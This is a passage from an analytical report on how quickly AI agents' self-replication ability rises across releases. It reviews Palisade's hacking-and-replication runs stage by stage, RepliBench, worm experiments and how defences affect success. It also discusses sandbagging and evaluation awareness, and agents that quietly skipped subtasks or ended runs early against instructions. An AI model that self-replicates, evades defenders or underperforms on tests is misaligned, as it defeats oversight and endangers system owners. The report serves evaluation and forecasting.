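| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

An evaluator who saw only the ten-step column would see success rates near zero until the agent passed about 80% of the individual steps, and then a rapid rise.

However, multiplication delays the rise in end-to-end success more than it steepens it. If an agent has a small error rate e at each of n steps, its chance of finishing is about exp(−ne). This chance is 10% when ne is 2.3 and 90% when ne is 0.105, so the error rate has to fall about 22-fold between the two, however many steps there are. For a single step to go from 10% to 90%, the odds of failure have to fall 81-fold. In log-odds, each step has to improve by 3.1 units in a very long chain and 3.3 in a chain of five,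 compared with 4.4 for a single step. If the steps all improve steadily and together, the chain therefore needs at least 70% as much progress as a single step, so a rise that would take a single step several releases can't happen in one release just because the steps are chained.

The steps are not independent, so the product of their success rates is only a rough guide to the end-to-end rate. AISI's top scores for the four parts of self-replication multiply to 22%. A generally competent agent tends to pass several steps together, which would raise the end-to-end rate above 22%, while mistakes carried over from earlier steps would lower it.

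### The debate over emergent abilities

Since 2022, researchers have argued about the effect of multiplying success rates. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One example was simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then did far better. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted either jump.

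Wei and colleagues already suspected that the scoring made some improvements look sudden. A test that accepts only an exactly correct answer can hide small improvements that add up, and on six of the tasks they found that models assigned more probability to the right answer well before their scores rose. They still thought this explanation was incomplete, because it did not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps should improve suddenly, and because some jumps occurred on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right.

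*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes apparent jumps in ability mainly to how tests are scored. In its mathematical model, the chance p of producing one correct token (a digit or fragment of a word) rises smoothly with the size of the language model. The success rate on a test that requires L correct tokens in a row is then roughly p^L, the same calculation as for a chain of L steps.

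"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. When the same answers were scored by their distance from the correct one instead of as right or wrong, performance improved steadily as model size increased. Even with right-or-wrong scoring, the smallest models did better than chance when asked many more questions. Earlier tests had been too small to detect their rare successes.

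Schaeffer and colleagues also attributed the jumps in LaMDA's scores on multiple-choice questions to the scoring rule. The usual rule gives a model full marks if it assigns the correct option the highest probability, and zero otherwise. A model can raise the probability of the correct option from 10% to 40% and still score zero if another option has a higher probability. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when the score depended on the probability itself. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under this rule or exact matching.

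Other researchers accepted the arithmetic but not the word "mirage". Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports several of their replies. Jason Wei argued that for abilities like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that some jumps remain even with single-step predictions or continuous scores. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University pointed out that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will jump or when.

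*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes another reply, in which Du and colleagues link the sharp improvements to a critical level of pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If they are right, some of the sharpness comes from the models themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the suddenness of emergent abilities contested.

The mirage argument implies that evaluators may be able to foresee a jump in completed self-replications by measuring success at each step and running enough attempts to detect rare successes. The jump would then be less surprising but just as large.

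### Long chains of simple steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the arithmetic around and asked how long a chain a model can complete. If every step succeeds with probability p and any mistake is fatal, the number of steps a model completes half the time is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

An AI that completes each step with 99% accuracy has a 50% chance of finishing a chain of 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy the chain grows to 138 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the chain, so a gain of half a percentage point can add as many steps as all the progress before it. METR's time horizons could therefore keep doubling while scores on short tasks hardly change. Ord's constant-hazard model of METR's results uses the same reasoning.

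To test this, they gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and had them keep a running total as the words came up. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first addition right almost every time. The models in this test answered without reasoning first, and even the best one's success rate fell below 50% within 15 turns.

Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in a model's record of its earlier turns, the model made more mistakes on later turns. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not. For models with this weakness, multiplying the accuracy measured on the first few steps overestimates the success rate for the whole chain.

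In another version of the test, models had to give the whole sum at once, and their score was the longest sum they could get right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If the errors were independent, GPT-5's accuracy per step would be 99.99% and Claude's 99.95%. That gap of about 0.04 percentage points is too small for any ordinary benchmark to measure, but it would make GPT-5's chain five times as long as Claude's.

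Real agents can often notice a mistake and try again, which this test doesn't allow. An agent that repaired half its errors in time would complete chains twice as long with the same accuracy per step.

### Palisade's end-to-end test

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which Palisade Research published in May 2026, tested whether agents could break into another machine and set up a working model there. A run succeeded only if the new copy answered requests.

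Users can't download the weights of Claude or GPT models, so the Claude and GPT agents copied the weights of Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The Qwen models copied their own weights. The rates in the table exclude runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 of 36 | 6% (2–18%) |
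| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 of 37 | 16% (8–31%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 of 36 | 81% (65–90%) |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 of 47 | 0% (0–8%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 of 85 | 0% (0–4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 of 36 | 33% (20–50%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 of 47 | 19% (10–33%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 of 25 | 0% (0–13%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 of 31 | 13% (5–29%) |
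| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 of 48 | 33% (22–47%) |

The interval for Opus 4.6 lies well above the one for Opus 4.5, so luck is unlikely to explain the jump. The difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 could easily be chance. The zeros for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are compatible with a small real ability. Schaeffer and colleagues found such an ability in the smallest GPT-3 models once they had asked enough questions.

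Refusals matter most for GPT-5.4, which declined more than half the time. Counting refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%, but lowers Opus 4.6's only from 81% to about 72%. The runs used several versions of the instructions, and if a model refused some versions more often than others, the remaining runs overrepresent the versions it refused less often.

GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B have the same success rate, but their tests differed. The Qwen agent had a smaller model to copy, and its scaffold let it delegate the copying to a second agent with a fresh memory. The Claude and GPT agents did everything in one session.

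### The stage that held the total down

Palisade also recorded how far each run got. The table below groups its milestones into four stages. Each percentage is the share of runs that passed a stage, out of those that passed the previous one.

| Model | Breaking in | Copying the weights | Starting the model | Getting an answer | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
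| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 86% | 81% | 23% | 16% |
| Opus 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 97% | 85% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 44% | 0% | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 29% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 85% | 41% | 100% | 33% |

For Opus 4.5, the stage success rates multiply to the overall rate of 16% (0.86 × 0.81 × 0.23). This is true by construction, because each rate counts only the runs that were still going, so it doesn't show that the stages are independent. Most runs failed at the last stage, which 26 of the 37 runs reached and only six passed.

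That last stage accounts for most of the jump to Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.5 had passed it as often as Opus 4.6 but otherwise performed the same, its total would have been 60%. If it had instead matched Opus 4.6 on every stage except the last, its total would have been only 22%.

Success at the last stage itself rose from 6 of 26 runs to 29 of 34, and the intervals for those two rates (11–42% and 70–94%) are far apart. So the jump did not come from many modest gains multiplying together, as it did in the five-step example.

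The previous release, Opus 4.5, had an equally large gain in copying the weights, with success rising from 22% for Opus 4 to 86%. The overall success rate rose by only ten percentage points, however, because most runs then failed at the last stage. Viewed alone, the overall rate shows slow progress followed by a leap. But the stage results already showed in November 2025 that 70% of runs were reaching the last stage, so one more improvement could bring the overall rate close to 70%.

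The GPT models had a different weak point. When GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 got as far as trying to start the copied model, they almost always failed. GPT-5.4 started it in 12 of 29 runs, and the copy worked in all 12.

For two of the Qwen models, the largest loss came at the handover from the first agent to the second. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B broke in during 25 runs (81%), but a second agent started work in only 10 of them. Qwen3.6-27B broke in less often, in 28 runs (58%), but handed over successfully in 27 of them, so it finished more than twice as often overall. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B broke in during 64% of its runs and lost half of those at the handover. Its copies made further copies in 9% of runs at the next target and 6% at the one after.

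According to Palisade, failures after the second agent started were usually caused by the agent running out of context or by slow file transfers, not by a lack of ability. A better scaffold might fix both problems, so a stage can stop being a weak point without a new model.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on an open model from 2025 in a simulated company network of 33 machines. The agent identified a machine's weakness in 82% of attempts and gained control in 44%. It then set up a copy of its software on 88% of the machines it controlled. This last figure was high because the team had given the agent special software for that stage, after seeing it make frequent errors without help.

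If the 88% applies to attempts as well as machines, about 39% of attempts produced a copy. Most of those copies relied on a model running elsewhere. In a separate test where the agent also had to set up the model, it succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts. Using that rate instead of 88% would lower the total to about 30%. Gaining control was the stage with the lowest success rate in this network, but the Claude and GPT agents in Palisade's test seldom failed at it.

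### Partial credit and finished copies

The Palisade results allow a direct check of the mirage argument, because the same runs can be scored either by counting working copies or by giving each run a quarter of a point for each of the four stages it passed.

| Model | Working copies | Average share of stages passed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 6% | 35% |
| Opus 4.5 | 16% | 68% |
| Opus 4.6 | 81% | 92% |
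| GPT-5 | 0% | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 60% |

With partial credit, the jump between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 disappears, and the larger gain comes one release earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues would have predicted something like this. But the GPT series still shows all its improvement in the last release, so partial credit doesn't smooth out every jump.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but rises smoothly on a finer one. For judging danger, the answer depends on how useful the unfinished work is to someone. If an agent copies a model but can't start it, that copy will not make more copies. So if the feared harm is a population of uncontrolled agents, the pass-or-fail score is the right measure, and the jump from 16% to 81% is real.

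A person with ordinary technical skill might be able to finish the last stage by hand, so the relevant success rate for deliberate misuse of Opus 4.5 is closer to 70%, the share of runs that reached that stage, than to 16%, the share that passed it. Opus 4.6 was a much smaller advance for such a person than for an agent working alone. Even failed runs could do harm, because nearly all the Claude and GPT agents that accepted the task broke into the target machine.

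The mirage argument is therefore convincing about forecasting but offers little reassurance. All-or-nothing scoring hides progress that evaluators could measure, so they should publish results for each stage. But when the harm requires success at every stage, partial credit only helps evaluators anticipate the sudden change.

### Speed in log-odds per month

Log-odds allow the jump to be compared with the slower trends in other tests. Opus 4.5 had six successes and 31 failures, so its log-odds are ln(6/31), or −1.64. Opus 4.6 had 29 successes and seven failures, which gives ln(29/7), or +1.42. The increase of 3.06 over the three months from November 2025 to February 2026 averages about 1 per month.

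Success rates on AISI's component tasks rose from about 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, an increase of 3.35 in log-odds. That is 0.14 per month if the rise took 24 months, or 0.12 if it took 27. Each doubling of the time horizon adds β ln 2 to the log-odds of success, or 0.55 when β is 0.8. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the increase is 0.15 per month.

| Comparison | Change in log-odds | Months | Per month |
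|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's component tasks, 2023 to 2025 | 3.35 | 24–27 | 0.12–0.14 |
| One doubling of the time horizon | 0.55 | 3.6 | 0.15 |
| Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 | 1.19 | 6 | 0.20 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 3.06 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 | 4.25 | 9 | 0.47 |

The last Claude release thus moved about seven times as fast as the two general trends, but those trends are averages over many tasks, while Palisade's Claude and GPT runs all used the same task. METR's repeated runs suggest that success on a single task goes from 10% to 90% over 1.6 to 2.4 doublings of the time horizon. At the current pace, that is a rate of 0.5 to 0.8 per month, just above the average of 0.47 for the whole Claude series.

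The last step looks even less unusual when measured in doublings of time horizon instead of months. Opus 4.6's time horizon was slightly more than double that of Opus 4.5, so log-odds on Palisade's test rose by about 2.6 per doubling. This is within the range of 1.8 to 2.7 implied by the estimates for single tasks. Those estimates and Opus 4.6's horizon are uncertain, but a large release and a test made up of one task are enough to explain the jump.

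Sampling error doesn't explain the difference from the general trends. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is wide, at about 1.9 to 4.3, or 0.6 to 1.4 per month. But even the low end is four times the pace that time horizons imply.

Success rates in the GPT series also rose fast. GPT-5.1 had no successes, so its log-odds are undefined, but the upper end of its interval is still 1.7 log-odds below the lower end of GPT-5.4's. Over four months, that is a rise of at least 0.4 log-odds per month.

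The figure of 1 per month is fragile for other reasons. It describes the faster of only two intervals between three releases. Counting that interval as two and a half months raises the figure to 1.2. Each Claude rate comes from about 36 runs on one target, a web application that the researchers built with a single easy flaw and no defences. The agents also knew which machine to attack.

Other tests were easier in some respects. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman removed some security steps from their test at Anthropic, in which GLM-5.2 had to spread a small model to eight machines. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report, GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five runs and seven in the other. That is 39 successes out of a possible 40, so the test could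 barely measure any improvement in the next model.

A harder target could make the Claude jump very hard to detect. If agents broke in only 10% of the time but did as well as before at the later stages, Opus 4.5 would produce a working copy in 1.6% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 8%. In 36 runs of each model, an evaluator would expect about one copy or none from Opus 4.5 and three from Opus 4.6, and could easily conclude that little had changed.

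## Whether the measured steepness holds outside the tests

Palisade's target machine had no defences, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic scorer, and AISI simulates the cloud providers its agents sign up with. Under real conditions, a dangerous ability could appear later or earlier than in the tests. Real conditions could also change how long success takes to go from rare to reliable, and only that would make the threshold sharper or more gradual than it is in the tests.

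### Delays and changes of slope

Suppose ordinary office work is so much messier than METR's tasks that agents find every job as hard as a test task ten times as long. An agent's 50% horizon for office work would then be a tenth of its horizon on the tests. Agents would reach any given success rate on office jobs 3.3 doublings later than on test tasks of the same length, or about 12 months later at the November 2026 pace of 3.6 months per doubling. But the rise would be just as steep. With a slope of 0.8, success on jobs of a fixed length would still take about 18 months to go from 20% to 80%, as in the tests.

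Other differences do change the shape. If customers reject a third of finished work however good the agent is, its success rate cannot exceed 67%. If the horizon for real work doubles half as often as the test horizon, the 18 months become 36. An obstacle that stops weak agents but not strong ones makes the rise faster than in the tests.

One low score outside the tests is compatible with any of these. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs results for several models under both conditions.

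### Other kinds of work

The largest measured differences are between kinds of work. In a January 2026 note on limitations for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that time horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but those for visual computer use, where the agent works from what is on the screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. Kwa also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes, when its software horizon was around two hours.

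These look mostly like shifts in level, because METR found similar exponential trends in the other domains. At the November pace, a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter means a delay of 19 to 24 months.

A delay with a single cause may not last, though. If agents lag on screen-based tasks mainly because they interpret images poorly, a model that interprets them well could make up five or six doublings in one release. The horizon for visual work would then rise far more steeply than the software horizon ever has. This matters for self-replication because some of its steps depend on one unusual skill, such as producing convincing images for an identity check.

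OpenAI observed that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. Price should be a decent stand-in for hours of work, so the success-by-length curve for these jobs seems close to flat. Kwa does not know why. A 50% horizon has little meaning for these jobs, and METR's slope can't be used to predict how quickly success on them will rise.

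METR's human testers, like its agents, start out knowing nothing about the project, so METR compares a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code would finish sooner, so an agent's horizon is shorter when measured in the time of experienced staff. If the advantage of familiarity doesn't grow with task length, the horizon should shrink by about the same factor for every model.

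The choice of tasks could also affect the measured steepness. Kwa says METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. If METR guesses well, models will go from failing these tasks to passing them sooner than they would for a random sample of difficult work, and a curve of success rates against model release dates will be too steep. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

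### Messy tasks and human graders

METR rated how "messy" each task in its suite is, and described the ratings as capturing some of the difference between its tasks and hard real-world ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of the time-horizon paper, reported that models performed much worse on messier, less structured tasks. No model in the study succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of tasks taking a minute or longer. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this should have been METR's main result.

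This result would have been more sobering in 2025. It is weak evidence about steepness, because a maximum of 30% in one generation of models is little guide to how fast the next ones improve. For an agent that would otherwise pass half its tasks, a drop to 30% is equivalent to about one and a half doublings of the time horizon at METR's shared slope of 0.84, or five months of progress at the current pace.

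Stricter marking may change the shape of the curve more. In follow-up work, METR found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when an automatic scorer does. According to *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026), maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software fixes. They objected to the quality of the code and to breaches of the project's conventions.

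If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every level of ability, an agent that improved from 10% to 90% on the automatic tests would improve from only 5% to 45% in accepted work, and could never reach 80%. But maintainers presumably reject less as models learn to write cleaner code. Code quality would then act like one more step in a chain, holding down the total at first and adding to its rise later. A single rejection rate can't show whether rejections will stay constant or fall as models improve.

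How far this carries over to dangerous uses depends on what counts as success. A maintainer of professional software cares whether the next programmer can read the code, but a copied agent only needs to run. Automatic scoring is therefore probably a better measure of success for self-replication than for professional software.

### Tasks that need judgment

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues moved further from tidy software tasks by including work that calls for judgment and bears on automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes two examples. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse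 than people.

METR's ratings of models' evaluation designs did improve, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. A count of useful designs would have stayed at zero throughout. The written grades show the gain, much as partial credit did in Palisade's test, but they are based on a few people's opinions and have no obvious unit. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

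There is good reason to think that progress is slower on tasks whose answers are hard to check automatically. Developers train models heavily by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Kwa points out that anything an evaluator can score automatically can also become training material. METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the developers do to avoid overestimating real-world performance altogether. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress on several measures clearly accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with harder-to-check answers.

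That would change the slope. For planning purposes, though, much of self-replication belongs with the checkable tasks, because an agent can test whether it has logged in, whether a file has arrived intact and whether the copied model responds. Judgment would matter more for staying hidden or earning money over months, where feedback comes late or not at all.

### How agents do inside OpenAI and Google

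Companies can also measure success on the work their own staff hand to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that success rates generally rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths. An AI classifier judged the outcomes and estimated how long each task would take a person, and OpenAI left out sessions where the outcome was uncertain.

Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. The success rate therefore falls more steeply with task length when agents work without help. That steeper decline would apply to an escaped agent, but someone misusing an agent could steer it as OpenAI's researchers do.

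*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives some figures from a follow-up that OpenAI published on 18 November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

Three days later, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the two companies' data with forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR-style horizons and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal 80% horizons must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

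Comparing each company's model with its own converted score gives smaller ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario was further off, with ratios of 111 and 114. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied. He concludes that forecasters should now rely on data from real work.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough check on the slope. If agents succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of tasks around two hours 50 minutes (the middle of the two-to-four-hour range on a logarithmic scale), β is a little under 0.6. The table compares this curve with one that treats the working week METR reported in November as a 50% horizon and assumes the shared slope.

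| | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal work | 12 min | 2 h 10 min | 0.58 |
| METR's tasks | 7 h 40 min | 40 h | 0.84 |
| Ratio | 38 | 19 | – |

The difference is mostly a shift in the curve rather than a change in its slope. At 50% success, OpenAI's internal work trails the tests by a factor of about 19, or 15 months at the current pace. Its curve is also flatter, which makes the gap about four months longer at 80% success. The slope is only a rough estimate because the calculation combines figures from different dates and perhaps different rules for counting success.

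One would expect a flatter curve from this kind of data, because errors in the estimated task lengths and the variety of the work both flatten it. Success rates of 79% and 25% on two kinds of job differ by 2.4 in log-odds, the same difference that four doublings of task length would make at the shared slope.

One of the three objections critics made to Naam's comparison is that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons. The figures above support this objection. Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours is for an earlier date than METR's November result, yet it is about three and a half times the 80% horizon that result implies. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain some of the 133-fold gap, but not the 33-fold gap, which compares OpenAI's model with itself.

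The third objection is that the samples contain impossible tasks. Researchers sometimes ask for the impossible, and METR removes broken tasks from its suite when it finds them. If 12% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, a curve with METR's slope of 0.84 would fit both of OpenAI's success rates. For the feasible tasks, the 80% horizon would be about 36 minutes rather than 12, and the 50% horizon would be a little over three hours. A thirteenfold gap would remain at both levels. So a modest number of impossible tasks could explain all the extra flatness but only a small part of the delay.

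Naam's finding about growth is harder to assess, because OpenAI says its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. At METR's pace, four months of progress should raise success on the two-to-four-hour tasks by about 11 percentage points. But if a fifth of those tasks changed from checking training runs to complex inference coding over the same period, that change would lower average success by about 11 points, hiding the improvement. Rerunning a fixed set of internal tasks with each new model would settle the question.

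Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) concludes from a wider assessment that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components are becoming automated with people still involved. This fits either account, because end-to-end success can stay low until just before it rises.

### Obstacles missing from the replication tests

Self-replication tests have been compared with the real world less than software tests have, because nobody should run them there. AISI uses simulated services where it can and keeps its agents in an isolated environment. A simulated cloud provider has no fraud department and doesn't change its sign-up page between tests.

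The effect of such obstacles on the curve depends on whether better agents can overcome them. The table shows how two hypothetical defences would change Palisade's results for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

| Condition | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested, no defences | 16% | 81% | 3.1 |
| Every run is harder by three units of log-odds | 1% | 17% | 3.1 |
| Defenders stop 70% of successful runs, whatever the agent | 5% | 24% | 1.8 |

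The second row is a pure shift. Better security makes the task harder, but success still rises as steeply with capability as before. The third row is a ceiling, which could arise if a cloud company checks most new accounts by telephone and no agent can get past the call. Even an otherwise perfect agent would then succeed only 30% of the time. If an agent learned to handle the call, the ceiling would disappear and success could jump.

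Human defenders probably produce something between the two. They have more time to notice an agent that works slowly or makes many mistakes. Suppose they stop 80% of Opus 4.5's otherwise successful runs, and Opus 4.6 works twice as fast. If the risk of being caught is constant over time, they would stop only 55% of Opus 4.6's. The success rate would then rise elevenfold, from 3% to 36%, instead of fivefold, but the change in log-odds would be slightly smaller than without defenders.

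Liu and colleagues' test with automatic shutdowns comes closest to measuring how opposition affects the steepness. Agents seldom managed to move to a separate copy, which shows how much a simple form of opposition can hold them back. But the test doesn't isolate the effect on steepness, which would require running the same task with and without the shutdowns. A real defender would also adapt. When AISI published RepliBench, it listed end-to-end tests in realistic security environments as future work and said the complexity of real systems makes them hard to build.

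### Why a test can understate what an agent can do

Several other influences make scores too low. The best measured is the cap evaluators set on how many steps an agent may take or how many tokens it may use. Until recently, raising the cap made little difference because agents lost track of what they were doing. AISI and the security company Irregular found that this has been changing since November 2025. On cybersecurity tasks, recent models can make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

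AISI has since also tested larger token budgets in software engineering, mathematics, academic work and healthcare. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that success rates rose by up to 25 percent across seven benchmarks, with notable gains in cybersecurity and software. Models needed more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer, and newer models benefited disproportionately from the larger budgets.

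A fixed token budget runs out on long tasks first, so it makes success fall too steeply as tasks get longer and can create a sudden drop where none exists. If token use grows in proportion to task length, ten times as many tokens would move that drop to tasks about ten times as long. A fixed budget also lowers the newest models' scores the most, which makes progress across releases look slower than it is. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, so its time horizons should be less distorted than results from tests with a fixed low cap.

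Better scaffolds also raise scores, and a developer who tests only new models would miss gains from scaffolds that arrive between releases. AISI's 2024 comparison of scaffolds shows that the gain can be large. It is still unknown whether scaffolds help strong models more than weak ones on self-replication, which would steepen the curve.

In Palisade's test, each new GPT model refused more often than the last, so counting refusals as failures would understate how steeply the models' ability rose. Claude's refusals showed no steady trend. Refusal offers real protection when an agent acts on its own, but much less against a person who rewords the request or retrains an open model to stop refusing.

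Quiet refusals are a bigger problem because they look like inability. During the RepliBench tests, agents sometimes skipped a key subtask that seemed ethically dubious, or ended a run early despite instructions not to. AISI described these behaviors as possible confounders but did not publish a corrected score. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon also considers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

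If every generation of models deliberately underperformed by the same amount, the curve would shift but keep its shape. It would be worse if a newer model recognised tests more reliably than its predecessors and held back more. Scores could then stay level while ability rose, and performance could jump when an evaluator changed the instructions or the model met a real system it did not take for a test. Repeated runs wouldn't reveal this, since a model that always holds back fails as consistently as one that can't do the task.

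## From success rates to harm potential near a red line

How much harm an agent does depends on what happens after it succeeds. If each success adds a little damage, harm rises as gradually as the success rate. But if successful copies make more copies, a gradual rise in the success rate can push harm past a real threshold. The numbers in the next three subsections are illustrations, not forecasts.

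### Harm that grows with every success

Suppose fraudsters use an agent for 1,000 attempts a year and earn $10,000 from each success. They take $500,000 a year at a 5% success rate and $1.2 million at 12%. Harm is proportional to the success rate, as in the formula Anterola and colleagues use for cyber and biological misuse. At the November 2026 pace, the average success rate takes about 29 months to rise from 10% to 90%, and harm would rise just as slowly.

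The number of attempts may not stay at 1,000, though. If each attempt costs $600, the fraudsters lose an average of $100 per attempt at a 5% success rate and gain $600 at 12%. Many more people would find the fraud worth trying above the break-even point of 6%, so harm could rise much faster than the success rate around that point. Costs and gains vary from one fraudster to another and from one victim to another, which would spread the change over a wider range of success rates.

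### One success in many tries

An agent looking for an unguarded machine to copy itself onto needs to succeed only once. If it succeeds in 1% of tries and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

METR's repeated runs showed that tries at the same task are far from independent. In the extreme case, a model always or never solves a given task, so a 1% success rate means it can solve one task in a hundred. Another 99 tries at the same task then leave the chance of at least one success at 1%. In a milder case, the model succeeds a fifth of the time on 5% of tasks and never on the rest. Its average success rate is still 1%, but 100 tries at one task raise the chance of at least one success to 5%.

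An attacker can get around this by changing targets. If the model can always break into one company in a hundred, trying 100 different companies once each brings the chance of at least one break-in back to 63%, provided their weaknesses are unrelated. Repeated attempts on a single well-defended target help much less.

With 100 independent tries, the threshold comes much earlier than with a single try but is only slightly sharper. The chance of at least one success rises from 10% to 90% as the success rate per try goes from 0.1% to 2.3%. That increase spans 3.1 units of log-odds, compared with 4.4 for a single try. The chance reaches 50% when the rate per try is 0.7%, about nine doublings of the time horizon before that rate reaches 50%. At the November 2026 pace, nine doublings take 32 months. The calculation assumes the logistic curve holds at success rates below 1%, where evaluators have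 almost no data.

Ordinary tests would miss such a model. Ten runs at a 1% success rate produce no successes 90% of the time, and an evaluator needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. GPT-5.1 made no working copy in Palisade's 85 runs, but that result is still consistent with a true success rate of 4%. At that rate, 100 independent tries would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

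Agreement between runs has the opposite effect on harms that require repeated success. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites an estimate by Merlet Echavarría that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If runs were independent and the slope were 0.8, it would be eight times shorter. A model that can take over one machine can therefore probably take over others like it, which matters if thousands of machines share the same weakness.

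### When copies make copies

In epidemiology, the reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. For self-replicating agents, R is the average number of copies each copy makes before someone shuts it down. An outbreak with R below 1 eventually dies out, while one with R above 1 may keep growing.

A self-replicating AI may still die out by bad luck while there are only a few copies. A copy's line ends only if the lines of all its successors end too. If the number of successors per copy follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, the chance s of lasting spread solves s = 1 − e^(−Rs).

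| R | Average total copies | Lasting spread from one copy | Lasting spread from ten copies | Generations to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 0% | – |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0% | 0% | – |
| 1.1 | no limit | 18% | 86% | 7.3 |
| 1.5 | no limit | 58% | over 99% | 1.7 |
| 2 | no limit | 80% | over 99% | 1 |

The exact percentages depend on the Poisson assumption. In the opening example, where each copy has exactly two tries, the chance of lasting spread at R = 1.2 is 56% instead of 31%. The threshold is R = 1 in both cases.

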